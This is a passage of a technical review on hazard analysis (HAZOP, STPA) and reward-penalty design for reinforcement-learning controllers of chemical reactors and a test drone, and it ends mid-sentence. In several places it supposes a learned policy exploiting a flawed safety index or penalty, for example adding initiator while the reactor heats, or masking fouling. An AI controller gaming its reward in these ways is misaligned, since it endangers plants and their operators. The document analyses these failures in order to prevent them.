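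The control system has three layers. The top layer, real-time optimisation, runs about once an hour and looks for the most profitable steady state subject to $S(x) \le 320$. A middle layer turns the answer into feasible targets. The MPC then works on a scale of minutes to reach the targets while keeping temperature and viscosity inside set zones. The three deviations, each introduced after 110 simulated hours, gave these reactor temperatures:

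| Deviation | Without the controller | With MPC and safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Feed temperature, 330 to 334 K | About 331.5 K | 321 K |
| Initiator concentration, 0.589 to 0.658 mol/L | No value quoted | 322.5 K, up from 321.4 K |
| Jacket inlet temperature, 295 to 301 K | About 331 K | 323.5 K |

The paper gives the second deviation as 0.689 mol/L in its set-up but 0.658 mol/L in its results, so the deviation is either 17% or 12%.

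With the controller, the reactor ended up about 10 K cooler in the first case and about 7 K cooler in the third. An ordinary MPC would also have counteracted the heating, and Marques and Alvarez report no run with the MPC but without $S(x)$, so these numbers do not isolate the effect of the HAZOP constraint. *Optimization and control of a continuous polymerization reactor* (Alvarez and Odloak, 2012), which supplied the reactor model and control structure, used no safety index, but its results cannot serve as the missing comparison because it tested the opposite disturbances, a colder feed and less initiator.

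That earlier study shows why a constraint is useful. With production rate as the objective, the optimiser raised the temperature target to 326 K, the top of its permitted zone. A reward for production would give an RL policy the same incentive.

### Checking the safety index

The formula is simple enough to check by hand. The arithmetic below is not in the paper but uses its published values.

At the steady state all three ratios equal 1, so $S = 200 + 100 + 25 = 325$. This is above the threshold of 320, so the constraint excludes the steady state it uses as a reference. To comply by cooling the reactor alone, the optimiser would have to cool it to about 319.4 K. This may be why the reactor was at 321.4 K rather than 323.5 K just before the initiator deviation. Some of the benefit in the first case may therefore come from a colder start rather than a better response to the disturbance.

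The viscosity term creates a more serious problem. According to the HAZOP table in the paper, all three deviations raise the temperature and lower the viscosity. The index treats a fall in viscosity as an improvement:

| Change from steady state | Change in $S$ |
|---|---|
| Reactor 10 K hotter | +12.6 |
| Viscosity 30% lower | −12.8 |
| Both together | −0.2 |

A warmer jacket would add about 0.7 per kelvin, which may or may not be enough to reveal the heating. The 30% is only an illustration, but the linear model that Marques and Alvarez give for their controller suggests that the effect is real. In it, raising the initiator flow by 10% eventually heats the reactor by about 0.4 K and lowers the viscosity by about 5%. The temperature term rises by 0.5 and the viscosity term falls by 2.5, so for this kind of heating the index moves in the wrong direction from the start.

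Inverting the viscosity ratio, so that thinner polymer raises $S$, would fix the sign. A temperature limit would avoid the problem, and the MPC already has one in its upper zone limit of 326 K. That limit may provide much of the protection that the paper credits to the index. A reward penalty based on $S(x)$ would have the same error, so a policy could earn more reward during training by adding initiator while the reactor heated up.

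The constraint is also limited by its place in the optimisation layer, which uses a steady-state model. $S(x) \le 320$ therefore applies only to the state where the plant should end up, not to the path it takes. An hourly check is defensible for the styrene reactor, where material stays for about three hours. It would be useless on the example reactor, where a small deviation from the unstable point doubles about every 15 seconds. *Distributed Safeness Index-Based Predictive Control for Enhanced Process Operational Safety* describes controllers that enforce a similar index inside the MPC. Its abstract reports a proof that these controllers always bring the plant back below the threshold after it has been crossed.

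Marques and Alvarez also left causes out of their HAZOP, because they wanted a constraint on the plant's state that applied whatever the cause. This is reasonable for setting a temperature limit, but less so for judging whether the controller can respond. If the jacket fluid is too warm because the cooling system is failing, the controller may lose the jacket flow as well. In their third case, the controller cut both flows to their lower limits, so it could not reduce the initiator any further. A HAZOP with a causes column would prompt someone to ask what happens if the initiator valve then sticks open.

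The table lists thermal runaway as the possible consequence, but the simulations did not produce one. The uncontrolled temperatures quoted for the first and third cases are only about 8 K above normal. The model also omits the reaction by which styrene starts to polymerise without an initiator, which Alvarez and Odloak consider significant only above 373 K. The simulations therefore provide evidence about temperature control near normal operation, but little about preventing a runaway.

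### Neural networks that predict the consequences

The studies above change one parameter at a time, as HAZOP teams usually do. *Toward HaZOP 4.0 approach for managing the complexities* (2020), a case study of a styrene polymerisation plant, argues against this because incident investigations trace almost all major accidents to multiple failures or domino effects. Combinations can be simulated, but their number grows quickly. Ten parameters with five deviation sizes each give 50 single deviations, 1,125 pairs and 15,000 triples.

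In *An artificial neural network approach to enrich HAZOP analysis of complex processes* (2024), Mokhtarname, Urbas and colleagues simulate many combinations of causes on a model of a real polymerisation plant and calculate indexes of how severe each outcome is. They then train neural networks to predict those indexes and to sort scenarios into three levels of severity. During a HAZOP session, the team can use the networks to estimate the severity of a new combination without waiting for a simulation.

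*Application of multivariable process monitoring techniques to HAZOP studies of complex processes* defines two operating ranges for a polymerisation plant, one for normal operation and a wider one for safe operation. A policy could use this distinction to act cautiously, rather than trigger an emergency stop, when the plant is outside the normal range but still within the safe one.

Mokhtarname and colleagues do not test whether a learned controller is safe or whether HAZOP would find its faults. Applying their method to a plant run by a learned controller would require new training data, because the consequence of a deviation depends on how the controller responds. A network trained on simulations with the old controller could rate a scenario as mild when it would be severe under the new one.

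Accuracy matters most where the plant's behaviour changes abruptly. In the example reactor, a feed 5 K too hot is harmless but one 10 K too hot causes a runaway, with the boundary near 7 K. A network trained only on those two cases would have no data on where between them the danger begins. It could misplace the boundary and still score well on average over thousands of scenarios. It is safer to use the network to rank the combinations and then run the full simulation for every scenario near a boundary between severity levels.

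## Finding the unsafe control actions of a trained policy

Simulated deviations show what the plant does when something goes wrong, whereas in STPA the analyst starts from the controller and identifies which of its commands would be unsafe, and when. This is no harder with a trained policy than with any other controller. An analyst can write "the policy raises the coolant above 300 K while the reactor is at 350 K" without looking at the network. The last step, explaining why the policy would issue such a command, is the difficult one.

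Thomas's *STPA Introduction* (2024) gives an example of how analysts normally explain an unsafe control action. A spacecraft's computer switches off the landing thrusters while the craft is still in the air. Working backwards, the analyst finds that the computer's process model has the craft already on the ground, because vibration from the unfolding legs triggered the touchdown signal early. An engineer can check each step of this explanation, since ordinary software has a variable for "on the ground" and a rule that uses it.

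The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists four general reasons a controller can behave unsafely: it breaks down, its control algorithm is inadequate, another controller sends it an unsafe input, or its process model is wrong. Breakdowns, unsafe inputs, and faults in the surrounding sensors and valves are the same problem for a policy as for any other controller. An inadequate algorithm and a wrong process model are hard to separate in a policy network, because the same weights hold both the control rule and the assumptions about the plant. Simpler controllers also contain such assumptions, and Leveson and Thomas count even the tuning of a PID controller as part of its process model.

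### Experiments in place of reading the algorithm

In *RL-STPA*, Steven Senczyszyn and five colleagues argue that applying STPA directly to an RL policy would mean covering every combination of state and action at once, which soon takes too much computation when both are continuous. They therefore look for loss scenarios by experiment. (The similarly named STPA-RL instead uses RL to help with the analysis.)

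The analyst defines losses, hazards and system-level constraints as in ordinary STPA, then replaces the control diagram with a list of subtasks. To find the subtasks, the analyst can split the mission into phases, group the states in which the network's internal activations look alike, or ask someone who knows the task. The policy still trains on the whole mission with a single reward, because Senczyszyn and colleagues want to keep the behaviour that comes from balancing several aims. Only the testing is split up, and each subtask has its own starting conditions and score.

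Next, the analyst looks for four kinds of unsafe control action (UCA): an action of the wrong size, an action at the wrong time, no action in a critical situation, and the right kind of action in the wrong context. This list adds size to the standard STPA types but omits duration. Leveson and Thomas already cover size, since they count an insufficient, excessive or wrongly directed command as a form of the "given" type. They also call their four types provably complete, so omitting duration leaves a gap, which matters for a reactor because a coolant setting that is right for ten seconds can be wrong after thirty.

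To find out what brings the UCAs about, the analyst disturbs the simulation and records where the policy fails. Senczyszyn and colleagues propose these ranges:

| Part of the loop | Disturbance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Random noise, standard deviation | 0 to 0.5 |
| Sensors | Blocked part of the field of view | 0 to 50% |
| Sensors | Delay | 0 to 5 frames |
| Actuators | Lag | 0 to 5 time steps |
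| Actuators | Random noise, standard deviation | 0 to 0.5 |
| Surroundings | Wind | 0 to 40 mph |
| Surroundings | Fog density | 0 to 1 |

The last item on the list is moving obstacles. The analyst works through a grid of such values and checks which conditions correlate with which failures. Senczyszyn and colleagues concede that causal understanding of the network's decisions remains limited.

The analyst can use the results to set operating limits within which the policy did well, and to change training, for example by adding more wind or a penalty for touching down too fast. After retraining, the analyst goes back to the subtasks and repeats the tests until the policy meets the safety criteria.

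### The drone test

Senczyszyn and colleagues tested a simulated delivery drone, not a chemical plant. The drone, modelled on the small Crazyflie 2.0 quadcopter, has to fly through a forest and deliver a package within half a metre of its target. The first hazard on their list is coming closer than 0.25 m to an obstacle.

They trained the policy for 20 million time steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RL algorithm, and divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The published results cover only obstacle avoidance. The drone starts on one side of a tree and has to reach a point at the same distance on the other side. A separate penalty scores how close it comes:

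$$\text{penalty} = -5\,\frac{d_{\text{thresh}} - d_{\text{lidar}}}{d_{\text{thresh}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{thresh}}$ is the minimum separation and $d_{\text{lidar}}$ the distance that the drone's laser sensor measures, so the penalty reaches −5 on contact. The success rate fell steeply as the wind rose:

| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
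| 18 m/s | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the rate was 90%. Senczyszyn and colleagues attribute most of the failures to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak or, in the 9 m/s wind, sometimes too strong. They conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions close to those it was trained in, with obstacles of constant size and wind up to 4.5 m/s.

That conclusion seems to conflict with their own definitions. Even in still air with a single tree, where every flight succeeded, the drone broke the 0.25 m rule. Their list counts this as a hazard, so the hazard occurred under the best conditions tested, and luck or skill kept it from becoming a crash. The number of flights is also small. Senczyszyn and colleagues ran 20 flights in each of the three cases whose flight paths they show, and the other percentages are also consistent with 20 flights. One failure in 20 is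 compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of about one in five.

Senczyszyn and colleagues varied the wind and the trees in their tests, but published no results for noisy sensors or lagging actuators, although the method calls for both. They also added a training stage of 3 million steps for each wind level and a penalty for flying too close, but left the results for future work, so the study doesn't yet show whether feeding the hazards back into training made the drone safer.

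It is also unclear how much STPA contributed. Many RL researchers would test a drone in wind without any hazard analysis, and the study does not compare STPA with ordinary robustness tests using the same number of flights. STPA's clearest contribution is probably the separate score for separation distance, since the success rate alone did not show the near misses in still air. A reactor study needs the same kind of score, because a policy can finish an episode with good concentration control even after taking the vessel several kelvins past its temperature limit.

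### Looking into the network and its training

DeepSTPA, a method that Qi and colleagues tried on autonomous emergency braking, examines the learned component in more detail. They first searched the literature and narrowed 144 papers to 31 that combined STPA with learning. Road vehicles were the most common subject, and none of the papers concerned a chemical plant. In 29 of the 31, the control diagram covered only the finished system in operation. Qi and colleagues object that the root cause of a learned component's failure may lie in its data or training, and that a diagram showing the whole network as one box can't help an engineer locate the fault.

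They extend the diagram in two directions. It now follows the component through its development, which for RL means preparing the environment, training, evaluation and deployment. The developer becomes a controller too, whose commands include the reward function and the simulated scenarios. The box for the network also opens into its layers. The braking policy was a deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network and picks the action with the highest estimated value. For comparison, Qi and colleagues took a published STPA of an emergency braking system. They give these UCAs as examples:

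| UCA in DeepSTPA | Where it arises | Visible in ordinary STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reward function | Preparing the environment | No |
| Wrong training settings | Training | No |
| Braking component gives no correct signal | Operation | Yes |
| Image-processing layer discards too much detail | Inside the network | No |
| Estimated value of the chosen action differs from the true maximum | Output of the network | No |

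The two inner entries are not really control actions. Leveson and Thomas warn against confusing a UCA with its cause, and a layer that discards detail is a cause. Someone could list it for almost any image-processing network without knowing that this one brakes a car. The remedies that Qi and colleagues derive for the last entry, such as more varied training data and a better balance of exploration, are equally general. Qi and colleagues developed DeepSTPA, and they rate it as comprehensive and STPA as partial in finding hazards and causes, but they also rate DeepSTPA as slower, costlier and harder to use. They report no experiment in which one of the listed flaws made a trained network brake late.

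Treating the developer as a controller is more useful. For the example reactor, an analyst could write, "The developer supplies a reward without a temperature term when the policy will run the reactor near 350 K." This statement includes a controller, a command and a context, and a colleague can check it before training starts.

A year earlier, an overlapping team (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) had adapted HAZOP in a similar way. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* presents their method, HILLS, which divides the system into three levels: the whole machine, the development of the learned component, and the inside of the network. At the lower levels, the nodes are activities and functions such as "labelling" or "feature extraction" rather than pipes and vessels. HILLS redefines some guide words, so "less" means a smaller amount of data and "part of" means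 an incomplete definition. It also adds new ones, including "wrong", "invalid" and "perturbed" (interference by an attacker).

The test case was an underwater vehicle that finds a dock and steers into it. At the level of the whole vehicle, the analysis works much like an ordinary HAZOP. For example, "no action" leads to an erratic path through the water, one cause is a camera that sends no data, and one safeguard is an acoustic guidance system. Misclassified images are also listed as a cause, but their origins can't be traced at this level. The lower levels add what the team calls latent hazards, which cannot cause damage directly, such as low accuracy from wrongly labelled images, contaminated training data, and network settings that discard parts of the image.

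The vehicle in the underlying project also used deep RL to plan its movements, but the published analysis covers only the component that recognises objects, so it provides little information about a learned controller. Some of the guide words still carry over easily to a reactor policy, although it has no labels. Applying "less" to the node "simulated disturbances" gives a training range narrower than the range the plant will encounter. This happened in the test by Bloor and colleagues, where the policy was trained on feeds up to 370 K and then given one at 375 K. Applying "part of" to the reward gives a reward that scores only concentration.

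The links between levels are a weak point in HILLS. It connects entries mainly through shared guide words, so "no localisation" at a lower level might explain "no action" at a higher one, but HILLS acknowledges that this works only if the experts happen to choose the same words. It also sketches a probability network, with invented probabilities, to link causes with remedies, and calls the network's practical use an open challenge.

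The two traditions also differ on when to stop the analysis. In HILLS, analysts may leave out the inner level once they have found and mitigated all hazards at the levels above. Leveson and Thomas insist that analysts keep a UCA even when a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail when needed. For a reactor with an independent high-temperature trip, a company under time pressure would probably prefer the HILLS rule. The stricter rule seems better for a policy that the company retrains regularly, since each new version may trigger the trip more often than the last.

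### A UCA table for the coolant

The example reactor is small enough to illustrate such an analysis. The table below is an invented example, with figures calculated from the two balances and the textbook constants. It assumes that the policy sets the coolant temperature every 25 seconds, within a range of 290 to 302 K. The two hazards are thermal runaway and lost production.

| Type | The policy… | Hazard | Constraint | Possible training cause |
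|---|---|---|---|---|
| Given, too high | sets the coolant to 302 K instead of 300 K when the reactor is at 350 K and 0.5 mol/L | Runaway; heating starts at about 4.2 K per minute | No more than 300 K in this state | Episodes never reach this state |
| Given, too low | sets 298 K in the same state | Lost production; reactor drops to a cool state with about 10% conversion | No less than 300 K in this state | Large penalty for heat, none for lost product |
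| Withheld | leaves the coolant at 300 K when the feed warms from 350 to 360 K and the reactor is in its cool state | Runaway from the cool state | Coolant below 298 K while the feed is at 360 K | Feed temperature never varied |
| Too late | waits 25 seconds before lowering the coolant from 300 K when the reactor is at 351 K and 0.5 mol/L | Runaway; reactor is at about 355 K when the policy acts | Respond within about 5 seconds | Simulator allows only one action every 25 seconds |
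| Too long | then holds the coolant at 290 K for another 25 seconds | Lost production; reactor keeps cooling after the coolant returns to 300 K | Warm the coolant again before the reactor is back at 350 K | Same control interval |

The first row takes one line of arithmetic. The reaction heats the vessel by 104.6 K per minute, and coolant at 302 K removes 100.4:

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = 104.6 + 2.09\,(302 - 350) \approx 4.2\ \text{K/min}$$

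This is only the starting rate. The reaction speeds up as the reactor warms, so after 25 seconds the temperature has risen by about 4.5 K, instead of the 1.7 K a constant rate would give, and is climbing at more than 20 K per minute. Going back to 300 K at that point would reduce the rate by only about 4 K per minute.

The result depends on using the right feed temperature. *Differential dynamic programming with stagewise equality and inequality constraints using interior point* (2024) has the same reactor constants and initial state, but gives the feed temperature as 300 K. *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (2023), an RL study of the same kind of reactor, gives it as 350 K, the value used in the calculation above. With a 300 K feed, the reactor in the first row would cool by about 46 K per minute, so the row would not describe a runaway. Before filling in such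 a table, an analyst should check that the simulator stays at a known steady state when started there.

Together, the first two rows permit only one coolant temperature, which no real cooling system could hold perfectly. A fixed limit on the action is therefore not enough near an unstable point. The constraint must also specify how quickly the policy must respond, so the last two rows are important despite their position in the table.

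In the "too late" row, the reactor starts 1 K too hot. After 25 seconds without a correction, it is more than 5 K too hot, and coolant at 290 K does little more than stop the rise. The example code by Bloor and colleagues limits the coolant to 295 K or above, and at 295 K the reactor would keep heating at about 10 K per minute. After 5 seconds, the error would be about 1.4 K, and coolant at either temperature would reverse the rise.

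In the last row, the policy does the right thing, but the reactor still heads for the cool state. While the reactor was hot, the reaction used up more of substance A than usual. After 25 seconds of strong cooling, the temperature is back near 350 K, but less A is left to react, so the reaction will release less heat. Even with the coolant at 300 K again, the reactor cools at more than 10 K per minute. A UCA with only the temperature as its context would miss this, as would a policy that measured only the temperature.

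To check a real policy against the first row, an engineer can feed the network 350 K and 0.5 mol/L and read off the coolant setting. Checking the timing rows requires a simulation. Either result would need careful interpretation for a policy from the first CSTR task by Bloor and colleagues, because the first row's 0.5 mol/L is well below that task's declared observation range of 0.7 to 1 mol/L.

The entries in the last column are guesses until someone tests them. One test is to retrain the policy with the suspected cause removed, for example with many more episodes that start near 350 K, and see whether the unsafe setting disappears. This would take several retrained copies, because two training runs can differ by chance. The results would be stronger evidence about causes than the correlations in the drone study, and the retraining should take little compute on a reactor with two state variables.

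### From a drone to a reactor

The drone study avoids a problem with continuous actions by treating a whole behaviour as the control action. Its UCA table lists only "obstacle avoidance", which the policy can provide or fail to provide, although the real output is a stream of flight commands. A reactor policy has no separate behaviour for avoiding a runaway, because the same coolant setting controls the concentration and removes the heat. The policy always sets some value, so "withheld" has to mean that it leaves the coolant setting unchanged when the state requires a change, as in the third row above. The analyst needs a process model to determine how large the change should have been.

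Chemical plants also run on different timescales from drones. A drone that is going to hit a tree does so within seconds, and 20 test flights are over quickly. The suite by Bloor and colleagues includes a crystalliser and an extraction column in which each control step lasts an hour. If the drone study's sensor delays of 0 to 5 frames became delays of 0 to 5 control steps, they would reach five hours on those two plants. On the CSTR they would reach about two minutes, which is longer than a runaway takes to develop from an error of 0.1 K. The ranges have to come from the plant's instruments and dynamics, and a HAZOP team would be a good source for them.

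Some hazards develop too slowly for a short test to reveal. For example, deposits on the cooling surface (fouling) gradually reduce heat transfer. In the example reactor, with the coolant at 300 K and the feed at 350 K, the cool steady state disappears once heat transfer has fallen by about 9%. A 25-minute episode with constant heat transfer would never show this. A policy might even mask the effect for months by making the coolant a little colder each week, until it reached the lower limit and could no longer compensate. To test for this hazard, the analyst has to think of fouling first, then start many episodes with different amounts of it.

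Dividing the work into phases is a good idea for plants, but the phases have to match how the plant operates. A drone takes off and lands on every flight, so ordinary training covers both, whereas a continuous plant may run for months between start-ups. The first CSTR task by Bloor and colleagues contains no start-up or shutdown. Each episode begins at 330 K and 0.8 mol/L and then moves between three nearby concentrations, much like a series of small grade changes, in which a plant switches from one product specification to another.

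Start-up can be far more dangerous than anything in the coolant table. A vessel full of fresh feed at 350 K contains twice as much A as the reactor at its 350 K steady state. It would heat at about 105 K per minute with the coolant at 300 K, and at about 84 K per minute even with the coolant at 290 K. The policy cannot prevent this. The unsafe action is filling the vessel with hot feed, so the control diagram has to include the operator or start-up program that does it.

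*Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*, the RL study of the same reactor type, also shows how much concentration matters. It uses a set of states from which some series of control actions can keep the reactor within its limits indefinitely. This set covers the full temperature range but only part of the concentration range. For this kind of plant, regions of temperature and concentration may be better subtasks than phases in time. An engineer could test the policy separately on the cool branch, around the unstable point and in the hot region, regardless of the phase of operation.

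### How far a sample of tests can be trusted

These tests examine only the cases someone ran. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, writing that RL-STPA "cannot provide formal guarantees for arbitrary neural policies" and that even systematic perturbation tests may miss rare cases.

Twenty runs without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14%. To support a claim of less than one failure in a thousand, an engineer would need about 3,000 failure-free runs, all drawn from the conditions the plant will meet. A grid of test conditions does not represent those conditions, so an engineer can use it to find where a policy fails but not to estimate how often it will fail.

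The number of grid points also grows quickly as variables are added. A grid over the example reactor with steps of 1 K from 300 to 400 K and 0.01 mol/L from 0 to 1 mol/L has about 10,000 states, which a computer can check in moments. Adding ten levels each of feed temperature, feed concentration, sensor error and delay raises this to about 100 million, each of which needs a simulation. A coarser grid can miss dangerous conditions, such as the feed temperature at which the example reactor loses its cool state. Senczyszyn and colleagues suggest replacing the grid with a search that concentrates on risky regions, which would help here.

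Ordinary HAZOP and STPA don't guarantee completeness either. Leveson and Thomas claim it only for their four types of UCA, and the contexts still depend on what the analysts think of. A fairer test of RL-STPA would give two teams the same policy and the same number of simulator runs, have one follow the method and the other choose conditions at random, and count the distinct hazards each finds. The searches found no such comparison for any learned controller, on a reactor or elsewhere.

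Formal verification avoids sampling by proving a statement about every input in a region. For a reactor policy, the statement might be that the coolant setting never exceeds 300 K when the reactor temperature is between 350 and 360 K and the concentration is between 0.4 and 0.6 mol/L. Senczyszyn and colleagues note that such methods scale badly to large networks, and they leave combining them with RL-STPA to future work. Size should matter much less for a small network with two inputs. The proof would still assume that the thermometer reads correctly and that the coolant reaches the temperature the policy sets, so sensor and valve faults would still need simulation.

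## Turning identified hazards into reward penalties

Once an analyst has written a safety constraint, the easiest way to get it into an RL controller is to subtract something from the reward whenever the policy breaks it. The network, the training algorithm and the simulator can stay as they are. Bloor and colleagues give the usual form in their survey, rewritten here for a reward instead of a cost:

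$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \sum_i \beta_i \,\max(0,\; c_i - \kappa_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is a quantity such as the reactor temperature, $\kappa_i$ is its limit and $\beta_i$ is the weight. The penalty is zero below the limit and, above it, grows with the size of the violation.

The penalty weight sets how much exceeding a safety limit counts relative to tracking error. Suppose the example reactor has a temperature limit of 360 K, and the reward before penalties is the negative squared error in concentration. A policy that misses its set-point by 0.1 mol/L loses 0.01 per step. With a weight of 1 per kelvin, a single step at 361 K reduces the total reward by as much as a hundred such steps. A HAZOP can rank a runaway as more severe than an off-specification product, but it doesn't supply the weight.

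Researchers often choose round numbers for penalties. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose test systems include a quadrotor, compares its method with penalties of 1 and 1,000 per violation. Kummer devotes a slide to how much to penalise unsafe behaviour in *Self-learning Agents in Process and Systems Engineering*, a talk on RL for process control.

### Why a penalty is not a prohibition

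An invented example shows what the penalty weight does. Running a reactor close to its temperature limit earns 1 extra unit of reward per hour, with a 0.5% chance of a violation each hour. Running it further from the limit earns no extra reward and carries no risk.

| Penalty per violation | Expected penalty per hour | Net gain per hour near the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 200 | 1 | 0 |
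| 1,000 | 5 | −4 |

With a penalty of 100 per violation, the best policy runs near the limit. Over 1,000 hours it gains 1,000 units and causes about five violations, which lose it about 500 in penalties. The chance of no violations in that time is below 1%. More training won't prevent these violations, because it makes the policy more likely to reach this optimum.

The table assumes that the plant keeps running after a violation. Many simulators end the episode instead, so the policy also loses its future reward. This loss can be a strong deterrent if safe operation earns a high reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour and the same penalty of 100, running near the limit stops being worthwhile once safe operation earns slightly more than 1 unit per hour.

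With a tracking reward, the effect reverses. The negative squared error is never positive, so ending an episode early avoids the negative rewards from the remaining steps. The penalty must therefore be larger than the total loss the policy would have accumulated by continuing.

*Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025) uses both early termination and a penalty on a simulated CSTR modelled on a real accident. A second reaction, which releases a lot of heat, becomes significant at 480 K, so exceeding that temperature ends the episode and adds a penalty of 100,000. The temperature still exceeded the limit at least once in each of the two training trials the paper discusses. The paper suggests that one trial may have ended with better control because it had exceeded the limit many times.

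A policy normally learns how heavily a violation is penalized by committing some violations, which is harmless in a simulator. Bloor and colleagues write that process applications typically need constraints to hold at every time step, during training as well as in operation, and a penalty does not guarantee this in either phase.

### Larger weights

Raising the penalty's weight is an obvious way to make the controller safer, and a theorem supports it. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that for a deterministic system, some finite penalty always makes the optimal controller safe, and any larger penalty also does so without making the controller worse at its task. "Safe" here means that the controller avoids failure from every state where failure is still avoidable. These states form the viability kernel.

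Both conditions matter for a reactor. The vessel full of fresh feed at 350 K heats at about 84 K per minute even with the coolant at 290 K. It is outside the viability kernel for a limit of 360 K, so no penalty on the coolant policy can keep it below that limit. Real plants are also not deterministic. If even cautious operation carried a small chance of violation, no penalty weight would bring the risk to zero, and a larger weight would only push the policy further from the limit.

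The theorem concerns the optimal controller, which training may not find. Massiani and colleagues warn that a very large penalty can lead to poor exploration and a numerically ill-conditioned problem, so they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice. That penalty usually can't be calculated in advance. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) finds that it also depends on the reward, the discount factor and, for algorithms such as SAC, the bonus the policy receives for varying its actions, which overcomes any fixed penalty if it is large enough.

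Rare violations cause a further problem, as the same invented example shows. The CSTR training run in PC-Gym has 50,000 steps of 25 seconds, or about 347 simulated hours. A policy that spent all of them near the limit would cause fewer than two violations on average, and about one training run in six would contain none. In those runs, it makes no difference whether the penalty is 100 or a million. In the other runs, the result depends heavily on one or two events.

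A developer can make violations more common in training by starting many episodes close to the limit, or from the deviations in a HAZOP worksheet. This gives the policy more violations to learn from, but it also increases the penalty's weight relative to the rest of the reward. If violations happen 20 times as often in training as on the plant, a penalty of 100 has the same effect as a penalty of 2,000 would at the plant's violation rate. That may be a sensible safety margin if the developer is aware of it.

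### Weights that adjust during training

Instead of choosing the weight, the developer can choose how much violation to accept and let the algorithm find the weight. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. The policy maximises the expected reward $J(\pi)$ while the expected total of violations $J_C(\pi)$ stays within a budget $\kappa$. A common method trains on the combined objective

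$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - \kappa\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

and alternates between two steps. The first improves the policy with the weight $\lambda$ held fixed. The second raises $\lambda$ if violations exceed the budget and lowers it if they fall short.

The invented reactor now has a budget of one violation per 1,000 hours. At a weight of 100, the policy runs near the limit and causes five, so the method raises the weight. Above 200, the policy stays away from the limit and causes none, so the method lowers the weight. The weight ends up hovering around 200, the break-even value in the table, without anyone calculating it. The best policy within the budget runs near the limit for 200 of every 1,000 hours, so it still violates the limit occasionally.

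A budget is probably easier to defend than a weight, since safety engineers already work with tolerable accident frequencies. For serious hazards, though, those frequencies are far too low for this method. If the target were one runaway in 10,000 years, no practical training run would contain enough simulated time to tell whether the policy met it. If no runaways occurred in training, the algorithm would lower the weight as if the policy were within budget. The method can regulate only events that happen often in training, so the developer would have to constrain a more frequent precursor, such as a temperature a few kelvins too high.

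### Tighter limits and a look ahead

Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, object that penalties and constrained Markov decision processes both satisfy constraints only on average. They set a joint chance constraint instead:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(x_t \in \mathbb{X}_t \text{ for every } t\big) \ge 1 - \omega$$

The probability applies to the whole run, not to each step separately.

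Their method, "oracle"-assisted Q-learning, gives the policy foresight. Alongside the usual network $Q$, which predicts future reward, they train a second network $G_j$ for each constraint. Its training target is the worst value that the constraint function reaches from the current step to the end of the run:

$$\hat g_{j,t} = \max_{t' \ge t}\; g_{j,t'}$$

where a positive $g_j$ means a violation. Pan and colleagues compare this to a car accelerating towards a wall, which has to start braking long before it gets there. The example reactor behaves in the same way. If the policy sets the coolant to 302 K with the reactor at 350 K, the temperature is still below 360 K at the next step but above it one step later. A penalty on the current temperature arrives after the mistake, whereas a well-trained $G$ would rate the coolant setting itself as a violation.

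The controller then picks the action with the highest predicted reward among those that satisfy

$$G_j(x, u) + b_j \le 0$$

The margin $b_j$, called a backoff, tightens the limit. It is needed because a network fitted to many simulated runs predicts roughly the typical worst value, so some runs will be worse than predicted. After training, Pan and colleagues simulate the policy many times and adjust each backoff until 99% of runs stay within the limit.

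Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues, in *Constrained Q-Learning for Batch Process Optimization*, test the method on a simulated bioprocess in which cyanobacteria produce the pigment phycocyanin. The policy sets the light and the nitrate inflow every 20 hours over a 240-hour batch. Nitrate has to stay below 800 mg/L, and the ratio of product to biomass must not exceed 11 mg/g. Starting concentrations and three growth parameters vary at random. These are the results from 400 simulated batches:

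| Controller | Probability of violation | Final product concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning without backoffs | 82% | 0.169 |
| Q-learning with backoffs | 1% | 0.166 |
| MPC | 53% | 0.168 |

The backoffs reduced the amount of product by less than 2% and removed nearly all the violations. That is a good trade-off, and the result suggests that the policy without backoffs was operating very close to the limits for very little extra product.

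The comparison with MPC is less convincing because only the Q-learning controller had backoffs, and engineers can tighten the constraints of an MPC controller in the same way. A fair comparison would have given backoffs to both controllers or to neither, and MPC did better when neither had them.

The 99% figure also depends on the model. Pan and colleagues set the margins and tested them on the same simulated process, with the same random variation, so a real culture that behaved differently could break the limits more often. About four violations in 400 batches are also compatible with a true rate of up to 2.5%. That rate may be acceptable for a nitrate limit but would not be for a runaway reaction, and tuning the backoff to a much smaller $\omega$ would require far more simulated runs.

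The method doesn't prevent violations during training either. The backoffs start negative, which loosens the limits, so nitrate can at first reach 1,300 mg/L before it counts as a violation. The backoffs then shrink towards zero as training proceeds.

Adjusting the margins after training can require training another policy for every setting tried. *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2021) uses Bayesian optimisation to tune its margins, called backoffs, on a simulated process in which microalgae produce lutein. It first trains a policy without constraints, then several constrained policies with different backoffs, and fits a statistical model to their results to choose the next setting to try.

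### Lyapunov-based constraints

The methods so far all need someone to specify a limit. Neto, Capron and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Lyapunov-Based Constraints for Control of an Unstable Reactor*, instead constrain what the policy learns about stability. A Lyapunov function is like a measure of stored energy. It is positive away from the target state and falls as the system settles. Finding one for a controlled reactor shows that the reactor is stable.

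Finding one is usually hard, so Neto and colleagues use something that RL algorithms already produce. The value function $V(s)$ estimates the total future reward from state $s$. With a tracking reward it is negative far from the set-point and close to zero near it, so its negative has roughly the right shape:

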